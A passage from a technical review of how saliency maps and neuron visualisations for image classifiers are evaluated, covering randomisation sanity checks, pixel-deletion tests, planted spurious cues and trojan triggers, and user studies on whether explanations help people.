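Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the tests used unsuitable images. A handwritten digit is alone in its image, and an ImageNet photograph usually has one centred object. A correct map of such an image marks the object, but a random network may also respond mainly to the object because nothing else is there. The trained and random networks' maps can therefore match even if the method is sound. In causal terms, the choice of task is a confounder because it affects both the network and the images used to test it.

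Researchers designed tasks where the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from a fixed group of classes that included espresso. A trained 18-layer CNN was about 77% accurate. Its guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both halves. In another, each image combined a digit with a random shape. Guided backpropagation marked the digit for a network trained to name digits, and the shape for a network trained to name shapes.

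This is good evidence that guided backpropagation depends on the network to some extent. However, Yona and Greenfeld judged a few example maps by eye and did not measure how much they changed. Their tasks also involve choosing between objects in different places. Chest X-rays are more like the original test images, because the lungs fill nearly every picture in the same way. Guided backpropagation could therefore produce convincing ribs and lung edges from an X-ray even if the network had learned nothing.

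The type of network matters as well. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, randomised three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored the changes in the maps by eye, with higher scores for greater sensitivity:

| Network | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
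| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLU steps. It did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has none, so the method behaves like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that also raised the SSIM scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the network than on the saliency method. Their ranking of networks is tentative because it rests on only 15 images and subjective scores, but the explanation for EfficientDet-D0 doesn't depend on the sample.

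### What survives when the top layers are random

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with conflicting results from two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse than gradient methods when the network was randomised, but better when the researchers blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured the drop in the network's output. Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the answer, but readers can check their arguments independently.

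Their first argument concerns noise. For each patch, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, identical maps give 1, maps with a covariance of 0.5 give about 0.5, and unrelated maps give about 0.005. The test counts a low value as a success. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random static each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps are speckled, so part of their good result may come from noise, and the score can't separate this part from real sensitivity to the weights.

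The second argument is that a partly randomised network may still work in much the same way, and if it does, a faithful map should stay similar. Many modern CNNs have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer CNN with skip connections, the network's 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals. The LRP map also barely changed, which was correct because most of the signal had bypassed the randomised layer.

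If the intact early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can depend on the grass, whether or not its weights are random. Strong activations also tend to persist through the randomised layers. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equal-sized groups of activations, one ten times as strong as the other. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. An area that strongly activated the last intact layer will therefore usually stay prominent in the map.

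These arguments apply while the early layers still have their learned weights. They are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even after all the weights had been randomised. Yona and Greenfeld's point still applies to a fully randomised network, since it may also respond most to the only object in the picture.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the network's weights. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. The abstract of the 2023 conference version, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, is milder than the 2022 text. In it, they warn that the test "can be overinterpreted" if treated as a primary criterion.

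Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two variants of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. Efficient MPRT replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of how much more complex, or roughly how much more disordered, the map becomes when the whole network is randomised. Maps that are already close to random noise cannot become much more disordered, so a method that produces them should no longer benefit from that noise. Hedström's *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), an earlier workshop version of the paper, reports that both variants made the test's results more reliable. Neither variant checks whether the trained network's map marks the right pixels.

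### What a pass is worth

When a ReLU network is given an ordinary picture of one object, a clear guided backpropagation map is no evidence that the network has learned anything. This criticism does not apply in every case, because the maps do depend on the network in some tasks and the fault depends on ReLU. An engineer who wants to use the method can make a second map from a randomised copy of the network and look only at the differences. The same caution applies to the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM.

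The case against Integrated Gradients is weaker. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 note by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, showing that it passes if the test keeps the signs of the attributions. The warning still applies to software that displays attributions without signs. Gradients and Grad-CAM still pass, but the size of the change after randomisation is little evidence of which method is better.

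A saliency map can pass these tests without being useful. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out that occlusion and RISE pass by design, because they use only the network's outputs. It also estimates that RISE may need tens of thousands of runs to get a clean map on a fine grid. A map made with far too few runs would be mostly noise but would still pass easily. Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray maps also passed this kind of check, although they were little help in finding the network's errors.

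Researchers have also designed saliency methods to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient times input and LRP so that less of the input image appears in their maps. For a network trained on shuffled labels, the ordinary gradient times input map still showed a handwritten 3, while the modified map did not. The change removes a misleading shape, but doesn't establish that the remaining pixels matter to a properly trained network.

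Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new transformer and treats correlations below 0.5 as evidence of large changes. The paper's measures ignore signs, which makes the test stricter for methods whose maps retain the shape of the image.

### Comparing activations inside the network

Randomising the weights would reveal little about neuron visualisations. Activation maximisation follows the gradient of the unit itself, so new weights would normally produce a new picture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore proposed comparing activations instead. If the picture generated for a "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do.

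They used InceptionV1 and visualised the units in its last layer, because each of these stands for a known class. The pictures came from the search over scaled waves that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert introduced. Geirhos and colleagues ran each picture through the network, recorded the activations in every layer, and calculated their rank correlation with the activations from photographs of the same class. They then placed the result on a scale:

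normalised similarity = (s − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s is the correlation between the visualisation and photographs of its class, s_same is the correlation between two photographs of one class, and s_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. If s_same were 0.5 and s_different 0.3, a visualisation with an s of 0.32 would score 0.1.

The visualisations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a picture made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

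The late rise is weak evidence that the network processes the pictures as it does photographs. The search raises the activation of the class unit, so the layers just below it have to supply activations that feed this unit. In the earlier layers, the pictures apparently produce different activations from the photographs. Olah and colleagues had interpreted some of these layers as detecting object parts, and a good picture of a cat ought to activate those detectors.

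### Should a visualisation have to pass?

Geirhos and colleagues argue that a network should process neuron visualisations in much the same way as natural images, because researchers use the visualisations to explain how it processes natural images. They allow for differences in the early layers, which respond to simple textures, but expect similar activations in the middle and later layers. They describe passing this test as necessary but not sufficient, and compare it to an X-ray that shows no fracture, which doesn't rule out other illnesses.

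A defender could reply that a visualisation is useful because it leaves things out. A photograph of a cat also contains a sofa, a carpet and shadows, and activates units for all of them. The rank correlation covers the whole layer, so a picture that isolated the cat's face would score lower for omitting the sofa. Exaggerating the fur might also lower the score, even if the network uses fur to recognise cats. An ordinary photograph of a cat would score about 1 without explaining anything.

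This reply is reasonable for a picture offered as an exaggerated hint about one feature. It is weaker for the claim that the picture shows how the network processes photographs, because a score of 0 means that even the cat-specific part of the similarity was missing. A fairer test might compare only the units that affect the "cat" score when the network processes photographs of real cats. The published test also covers one network, one method and only class units, so it doesn't show how well visualisations of inner units would do.

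*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) extends the comparison to saliency maps by measuring how much the activations for altered images differ from those for the clean image at each layer of ResNet50. Gradient-based methods led to larger differences than several other methods, including variants designed to keep the activations close. The paper treats similar activations as evidence only that the internal state is preserved, and uses a separate intervention to test whether the network depends on the marked features. The visualisation test has the same limitation, since two images can activate the same units without those units causing the class score in both cases.

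Some newer visualisation methods should do better. VITAL, for example, already optimises its pictures to match the activations of real images, which is close to what the test measures. Görgün and colleagues plotted the activations of ResNet50's penultimate layer for five breeds of dog. VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, while pictures made by the older wave-based search clustered at a single point away from all the photographs. DeepInversion, which also uses statistics of real activations, produced pictures that fell in the right groups, but the dogs in them were hard to recognise, so evidently a picture can have activations similar to those of real images without being easy for people to understand.

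This is encouraging, but a plot of the penultimate layer doesn't show whether the pictures take the same route through the middle of the network. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet50 was enough to produce good pictures, so a more demanding check would match those two blocks and then run Geirhos and colleagues' comparison on the blocks in between.

Passing any of these tests wouldn't protect against deliberate tampering, because someone who controls the network or its input can alter both saliency maps and neuron visualisations.

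## Tests with removed pixels, known answers and planted flaws

If a saliency map changes when researchers randomise a network's weights, the map depends on what the network learned, but it may still mark the wrong pixels. To check this, researchers need something to compare the map with. They can remove the marked pixels and record how the network's output changes, or build a known answer into the images or the network and check whether the map shows it.

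### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes patches of an image from highest to lowest attribution and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the confidence curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a larger area is better. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* credits Petsiuk and colleagues with popularising both tests.

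Suppose an X-ray has three patches, and the network's probability of pneumonia depends on which of them are visible:

| Visible patches | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

One map ranks three patches A, B, C, and another ranks them B, A, C. Deleting the patches in the first map's order gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under this curve is 0.50 if its full width is 1. The second map's order gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, with an area of 0.40. The second map therefore does better on deletion, where a smaller area is better. The first does better on insertion, where a larger area is better, with 0.57 against 0.40.

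Both test results are correct. Patch A raises the probability most on its own, but removing it makes no difference while B and C are visible. A map ranks the patches only once, so it can't show both facts.

### Retraining and filling in

The usual objection to both tests is that they show the network images unlike any in its training data. As with occlusion, the network's confidence may therefore drop partly because the altered region looks unfamiliar, not just because the original pixels are missing.

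Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar images with a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They removed the pixels that a saliency method ranked highest, trained a new network on the altered images so that the missing pixels would no longer be unfamiliar, and measured how far its accuracy fell. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, several attribution methods did about as well as random rankings.

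However, retraining changes the network under test. If pneumonia is visible in both lungs and the original network uses only the left one, a faithful map marks the left lung. After ROAR removes those pixels, the new network can learn to use the right lung and lose almost no accuracy, so the faithful map scores poorly. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label the marked pixels add to the other pixels, which is only indirect evidence of what the original network used. It also takes a lot of computation, because every method and every fraction of removed pixels needs its own training run.

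A fixed fill colour causes another problem, because the shape of the hole can reveal the label. If a map marks a bird's outline and the test paints that area grey, a retrained network can recognise the bird from the grey shape. ROAD, which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, fills each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise, and does not retrain the network. A missing pixel between values of 0.4 and 0.6 would get roughly 0.5. This makes the hole less conspicuous, but a large filled area is still smoother than real lung tissue.

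### Breast MRI, September 2026

The clearest recent evidence on these choices comes from *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, which tested seven saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The dataset has 1,022 scans of single breasts, 116 of them in the test set. The network is a vision transformer, so the numbers don't apply directly to CNNs. The test removed patches in steps of 5% and compared four ways of removing them. One of these, attention masking, stops the transformer from using a patch at all, so it needs no replacement pixels, but an ordinary CNN has no equivalent.

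Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention with gradients, did best. The table shows their areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

| Replacement for removed patches | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, beyond any real value | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White, beyond any real value | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
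| The darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| None (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM, at 0.358, is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat it by 0.176. The order probably hardly matters with black patches because they are so extreme that they disrupt the network wherever they are. An engineer who used only black patches might conclude that none of the maps was faithful.

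The study also reports that the order of the two best methods depends on the test. Grad-CAM does better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621), and Gradient Attention Rollout does better over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117). This is weak evidence that the ranking changes, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap in both tests.

A much larger change came from making the maps class-agnostic. Some attention methods produce one map per scan, regardless of class. To compare Grad-CAM with them fairly, the researchers averaged its maps over the three classes. Its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, and it fell from joint first to last among the methods, ahead of only the random order. The averaged version also uses absolute gradients in place of the ReLU, so averaging may not account for the whole change. Still, the result suggests that much of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from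 producing a map for a specific class.

The network was only 57% accurate. The test is still valid, because a map should be faithful to an inaccurate network too, but the rankings may differ for a more accurate one.

### Birds made of known parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed the *FunnyBirds* dataset so that images with parts removed would be familiar to the network. Its cartoon birds have five parts (beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail), and each of the 50 species has its own combination. Software renders the birds from different viewpoints with random objects in the background. Half of the 50,000 training images could have parts missing, and the network learned to treat every species that matched the remaining parts as a valid answer. A bird without a beak is therefore a normal input, and removing the beak tests only what the beak contributes.

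The benchmark combines three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Completeness:** Keeping only the marked parts should preserve the network's answer, removing them should change it, and parts that don't matter should stay unmarked.
- **Correctness:** The map should rank the parts in the same order as the drops in class score when each part is removed alone.
- **Contrastivity:** Maps for two other species should mark the parts that the bird shares with each of them.

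The correctness score is 0.5 + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation, so a score of 0.5 means no correlation at all. The table converts it back to ρ for two CNNs:

| Method | Mean score, VGG-16 | Mean score, ResNet50 | ρ, VGG-16 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
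| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. Its gap to Grad-CAM on VGG-16 is not meaningful, because retraining a network changed the mean score by up to 0.039. LIME's mean score of about 0.3 is also misleading. Hesse and colleagues treated its maps as marking pixels only as important or unimportant, which left correctness and contrastivity undefined. They counted both as 0 in the average. LIME's completeness was close to that of Integrated Gradients.

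The best result, 0.90, came from BagNet, a CNN that classifies small patches separately and adds up the evidence. An attribution map describes such a network well because the network works by addition, so the high score is due partly to the network rather than to the method used to explain it.

Most methods identified which parts mattered but not how much each one mattered. On ResNet50, the rank correlations in the table are all below 0.2. The dataset's design shows which parts are sufficient but not their relative importance, and the researchers produced the reference ranking by removing one part at a time. Part of the problem may lie in that ranking, because removing parts individually, like occlusion, underrates parts that can substitute for each other. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified network that processes each part individually.

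### Bugs in the training data

Other researchers train a network to make a specific mistake and then check whether a map reveals it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a CNN on images in which birds always appeared against a sky and dogs always appeared against a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned to use the background. Maps from the methods they tested gave high attributions to the background.

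The maps were less useful for finding wrong labels. After the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network trained with the correct label. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two was 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. This doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful. The network trained on the flipped labels still classified 91.7% of validation images correctly, so both networks may have relied on the same features.

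In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs, the network's answers and one of three kinds of map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network. For a sound network, the median was 4 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For the network that relied on backgrounds, it was 2 with gradient or SmoothGrad maps and again 3 with Integrated Gradients. Participants rejected networks with the other bugs more firmly, but mainly because they knew what the breeds looked like and could see that the answers were wrong. A doctor checking an uncertain diagnosis might not be able to spot wrong answers this way.

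### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user, unlike the researchers in the bamboo experiment, doesn't know where to look. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class.

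Adding the planted cue to images of other classes tested whether a network relied on it. A network counted as relying on the cue if its prediction switched to the marked class for more than 85% of these images, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched. This check needs no saliency map, but the person doing it has to know which cue to add.

When the test image contained a tag, maps from a network that relied on it usually highlighted it. The trouble is that maps from a normal network did too. The next table shows how closely gradient maps matched a picture in which only the tag was bright, measured by SSIM:

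| Images with a tag | Network relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knees | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For the dogs, the normal network's maps matched the tag slightly better than those of the network that relied on it, so a bright tag in a gradient map is weak evidence that the network uses the tag. Guided backpropagation matched the tag best in the networks that relied on it, scoring 0.81 on the hand X-rays, but it also scored 0.61 on the normal network. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

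An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of untagged images from networks that relied on the tag and from normal networks. They conclude that the maps didn't reveal the problem. The guided backpropagation results support this, since the two networks' maps of hands had an SSIM of 0.75. For the other three methods, the SSIM was only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers class as weak similarity, so those maps did differ. But an engineer usually has no normal copy of the network for comparison, and two normal networks may also produce different maps.

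*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unsuspected cues, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". Both papers may be right, because a statistical test can detect a difference between two sets of maps even if a person looking at one map would see nothing odd.

The 2022 study also tested 200 people, and some of them saw no explanation. Half the conditions came with a warning about possible spurious cues. These were the median ratings for a network that relied on one:

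| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Among participants who had no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad maps were significantly less willing to recommend the network than those who saw nothing, but their median of 3 indicates hesitation rather than rejection. The only participants who clearly rejected the network were those who had a warning and saw TCAV results. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user specifies, such as "tag". Its success fits the rest of the study, because someone has to think of the concept before TCAV can test it.

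### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted 12 triggers, known as trojans, in ResNet50. For example, they trained the network to call any photograph containing a smiley-face sticker a bullfrog. The triggers were four stickers, four visual styles such as jelly beans, and four ordinary objects such as a fork. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and each sticker fooled the network on at least 85% of the images meant to set it off, so the trigger is a known cause of the output.

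The researchers ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images with stickers. They compared each map with a correct one, which had 1 at every sticker pixel and 0 elsewhere, by measuring the average difference per pixel. Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but only occlusion often beat a blank map, and most methods almost never did.

Scoring better than a blank map is harder than it sounds. The sticker covers 64 × 64 = 4,096 of the image's 50,176 pixels, so a blank map has a total error of 4,096. A map with 1 on the sticker and 0.1 everywhere else would show the sticker clearly, but its error would be 46,080 × 0.1 = 4,608, which is worse than the blank map's. Yet a map with one bright pixel on the sticker and nothing else would score better than the blank one. Casper and colleagues accept that a map can score worse than the blank one and still be informative.

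The final version of the paper replaced this measure with correlation, which gives the hazy map a perfect score of 1. A blank map has no variation and so no correlation, which leaves the edge detector as the baseline. The final version also added a second CNN, VGG-19. Occlusion was again the only method that consistently beat the baseline. Plain gradients, LIME and a few others were modestly better than the edge detector on average.

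Occlusion's lead therefore doesn't depend on the measure. It may depend on the trigger, since a sticker is a compact patch and occlusion works by covering compact patches. The researchers warn that occlusion has difficulty with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that act together. The hospital traces that Zech and colleagues found across most of the X-ray would be much harder for occlusion to locate.

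### Triggers that people have to find in synthesised images

A saliency map can show a sticker only if the engineer already has an image containing it. Casper and colleagues therefore tested whether images synthesised from the network alone could reveal the 12 triggers. They compared nine methods, including neuron visualisation, and surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 who saw the results of all nine. Participants looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time.

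No single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time. Neuron visualisations made with scaled waves, the standard technique of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, were among the worst and showed no convincing sign of success. Visualisations of the same class unit were among the best when a small network generated the image, so the technique for making the image evidently mattered as much as the choice of unit.

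The researchers also visualised the ten inner neurons that most raised the score of the trigger's class. These pictures were less helpful than pictures of the class unit itself. Many of the chosen neurons had little to do with the trigger, and a trigger may activate a combination of neurons rather than a single one. This is evidence against the common hope that pictures of inner neurons will reveal a network's faults.

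The other successful methods came from research on fooling networks. They search for a patch that makes the network give the wrong answer when pasted onto many different photographs, so there is evidence that every patch affects the output. Even these methods failed on the visual styles. Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the best average, though not by a statistically significant margin.

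In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) examined whether visualisations of anomalously trained networks differ from those of normal ones. The methods they tested could expose starkly anomalous networks but were poor at detecting subtler faults.

### Why the measures disagree

Tests of faithfulness often contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have produced incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. One cause is that deletion and insertion measure different effects of the same patches, as in the three-patch X-ray. Another is that two ways of scoring a map against the same correct answer can give opposite results, as with the hazy map.

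A method's score can also depend on which reference map is treated as correct. In the 2020 experiment with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues compared 15 methods with two reference maps. The first marked the whole background evenly. The second weighted the background by the attributions computed for it without an animal. Two variants of SmoothGrad had the lowest SSIM scores against the first map, 0.06 and 0.08, and the highest against the second, 0.89 and 0.98. One of these variants squares the attributions, which turns values of 1 and 0.1 into 1 and 0.01 and leaves most of the background nearly dark. The result looks very different from an evenly bright background but closely resembles another map with the same dark areas. Methods score lower against the first reference if they don't spread their attributions evenly, although nothing shows that the network used every part of the sky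 equally.

The result also depends on how similarity is measured. The same study made maps of clothing images with a network trained on clothing and with one trained on ImageNet. The two networks' gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.57, a moderate resemblance, and a person would notice the shirt in both. But the rank correlation of the pixels was about zero, meaning that a pixel's importance in one map had almost no relation to its importance in the other.

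An engineer can avoid much of this confusion by choosing a measure that suits the decision. To test whether a pneumonia score would change without a side marker, the engineer can replace the marker with a realistic fill. If the aim is to help a person notice the marker, brightness relative to the surroundings matters more than the total error. An average over several measures, like the mean score in *FunnyBirds*, hides differences the engineer needs to know about.

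### From a known answer to an ordinary network

A poor result on a planted flaw is more informative than a good one. The planted cues were mostly visible, confined to one place and strongly tied to a class, and the researchers knew what they were. If gradient maps can't distinguish a network that uses a tag from one that ignores it under these conditions, there is little reason to trust them to reveal a faint cue in a hospital's own data. Casper and colleagues similarly say that planted triggers may be much easier to find than real faults, but they caution that 12 triggers and a multiple-choice survey aren't enough to reject a method.

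Success on one test is a less reliable guide to other cases. Occlusion's results with stickers support using it to look for side markers, because markers are also small, compact and separate from the anatomy. Those results are little evidence that it would reveal a network's reliance on scanner noise or a slight difference in contrast between hospitals. Rankings from one network may also not hold for another, given that Grad-CAM's rank correlation in *FunnyBirds* fell from 0.50 on VGG-16 to 0.10 on ResNet50.

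Pictures can suggest testable predictions even about an ordinary network, where nobody knows the right answer. Casper and colleagues tested such predictions with SNAFUE, one of their own methods, on a ResNet18 with no planted triggers. SNAFUE synthesises patches that fool the network, finds real images that cause similar activations, and pastes those onto new photographs. They found, for instance, that adding a cat could make the network mistake a photocopier for a printer. Across 5,000 pairs of similar classes, 6.9% of SNAFUE's 50,000 real patches changed the network's answer to the intended class at least half the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the intended class.

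## Experiments with people who use the pictures

Some experiments test whether people do better with the picture than without it, whereas deleting pixels or planting stickers tests whether the picture matches how the network behaves. In some experiments with people, participants predict what the network will output for a new image. In others, they decide whether an output is correct or say how much they trust it. Predicting outputs, spotting mistakes and trusting the network don't always go together. An engineer who has noticed that an X-ray network responds to side markers may predict its pneumonia scores well without knowing which patients have pneumonia. A doctor may trust the same network more after seeing neat heatmaps without getting better at predicting its scores or catching its mistakes.

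None of these tasks tests whether a picture accurately reflects what the network computes. People can find an inaccurate saliency map persuasive if it highlights a plausible area, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray. Even an accurate map is useless to people who can't tell what it marks. To show that a picture helped, researchers also need a control group that gets everything except the picture, because people may do well with only the input image and the network's answer.

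### Predicting the network's answers

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background whether a CNN would recognise the cat or horse in 14 new photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar examples and how the network had classified them. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The difference is about half a standard deviation, but it is less than one extra correct prediction over 14 photographs.

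The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who saw maps, 83.9% of the listed features were ones a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. People without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. The maps could also have distracted people from real causes, because a network may depend on overall contrast or lighting, which a map can't mark in any one place.

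Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted the outcome correctly for 79.4% of the animals it recognised, but only 36.7% of those it missed. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these cases. They also point out that a map for a missed animal usually highlights very little, so it doesn't show what the network failed to find.

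Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online for a similar test with three sets of images. Participants studied five images with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice. While studying, each group saw one of six kinds of map, no map, or a control map that marked eye-catching areas without using the network. The control map tested whether any extra picture would make people pay more attention. After screening, each group had about 30 people per set of images.

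The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps, averaged over the three rounds:

| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

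The network that classified huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for those without maps. For leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients significantly improved people's predictions. No map had a significant effect for kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, half of which the network had misclassified. Colin and colleagues say the control map reduced accuracy and infer that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, because the reductions were small and the control group did slightly better on leaves than the group without maps.

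### Predicting a unit's response

Researchers have tested neuron visualisations in much the same way. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people nine reference images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. Participants chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. The ten participants were right 82% of the time when the reference images were neuron visualisations and 92% of the time when they were real photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

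A second experiment with 23 people also found that photographs worked better, and people who knew about CNNs did no better than those who didn't. When participants saw only one highly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% with a visualisation and 73% with a photograph. Articles that print a single visualisation per unit therefore help readers much less than one would expect from the 82% figure.

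Even that figure is close to a best case, because the two photographs in each trial came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. Photographs with similar activations would be harder to compare. The real reference images also had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues accept this because people mainly want to know how units respond to natural images.

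*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested whether synthetic images are better at isolating the cause of a unit's response. People predicted how covering part of an image would change the unit's activation. Their accuracy was 68% with neuron visualisations and 60% without any reference images. The visualisations therefore gave people some causal information, but simpler pictures of what activates the unit helped about as much.

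Both experiments used the scaled-wave method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, so they don't show how well people would do with later methods such as MACO or VITAL. Results from InceptionV1, a network from 2014, may also be too optimistic for current models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a large experiment on nine vision models, in which units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data. Units in the newest models appeared harder to interpret than those in older ones.

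### Catching the network's errors

A doctor usually wants to know whether the network is right about this patient. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people a photograph with a CNN's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest were adversarial images, altered to fool the network. The control group saw nothing else. The other groups also saw one of four aids:

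| Additional aid | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest class score. A separate program made the maps of the most prominent object without using the classifier. The similar training images came from the class the network had chosen, so people could see whether the photograph resembled that class. This helped with the everyday objects in ImageNet, where a mismatch is often obvious, but hurt with dog breeds, because a wrong breed can look almost the same as the right one.

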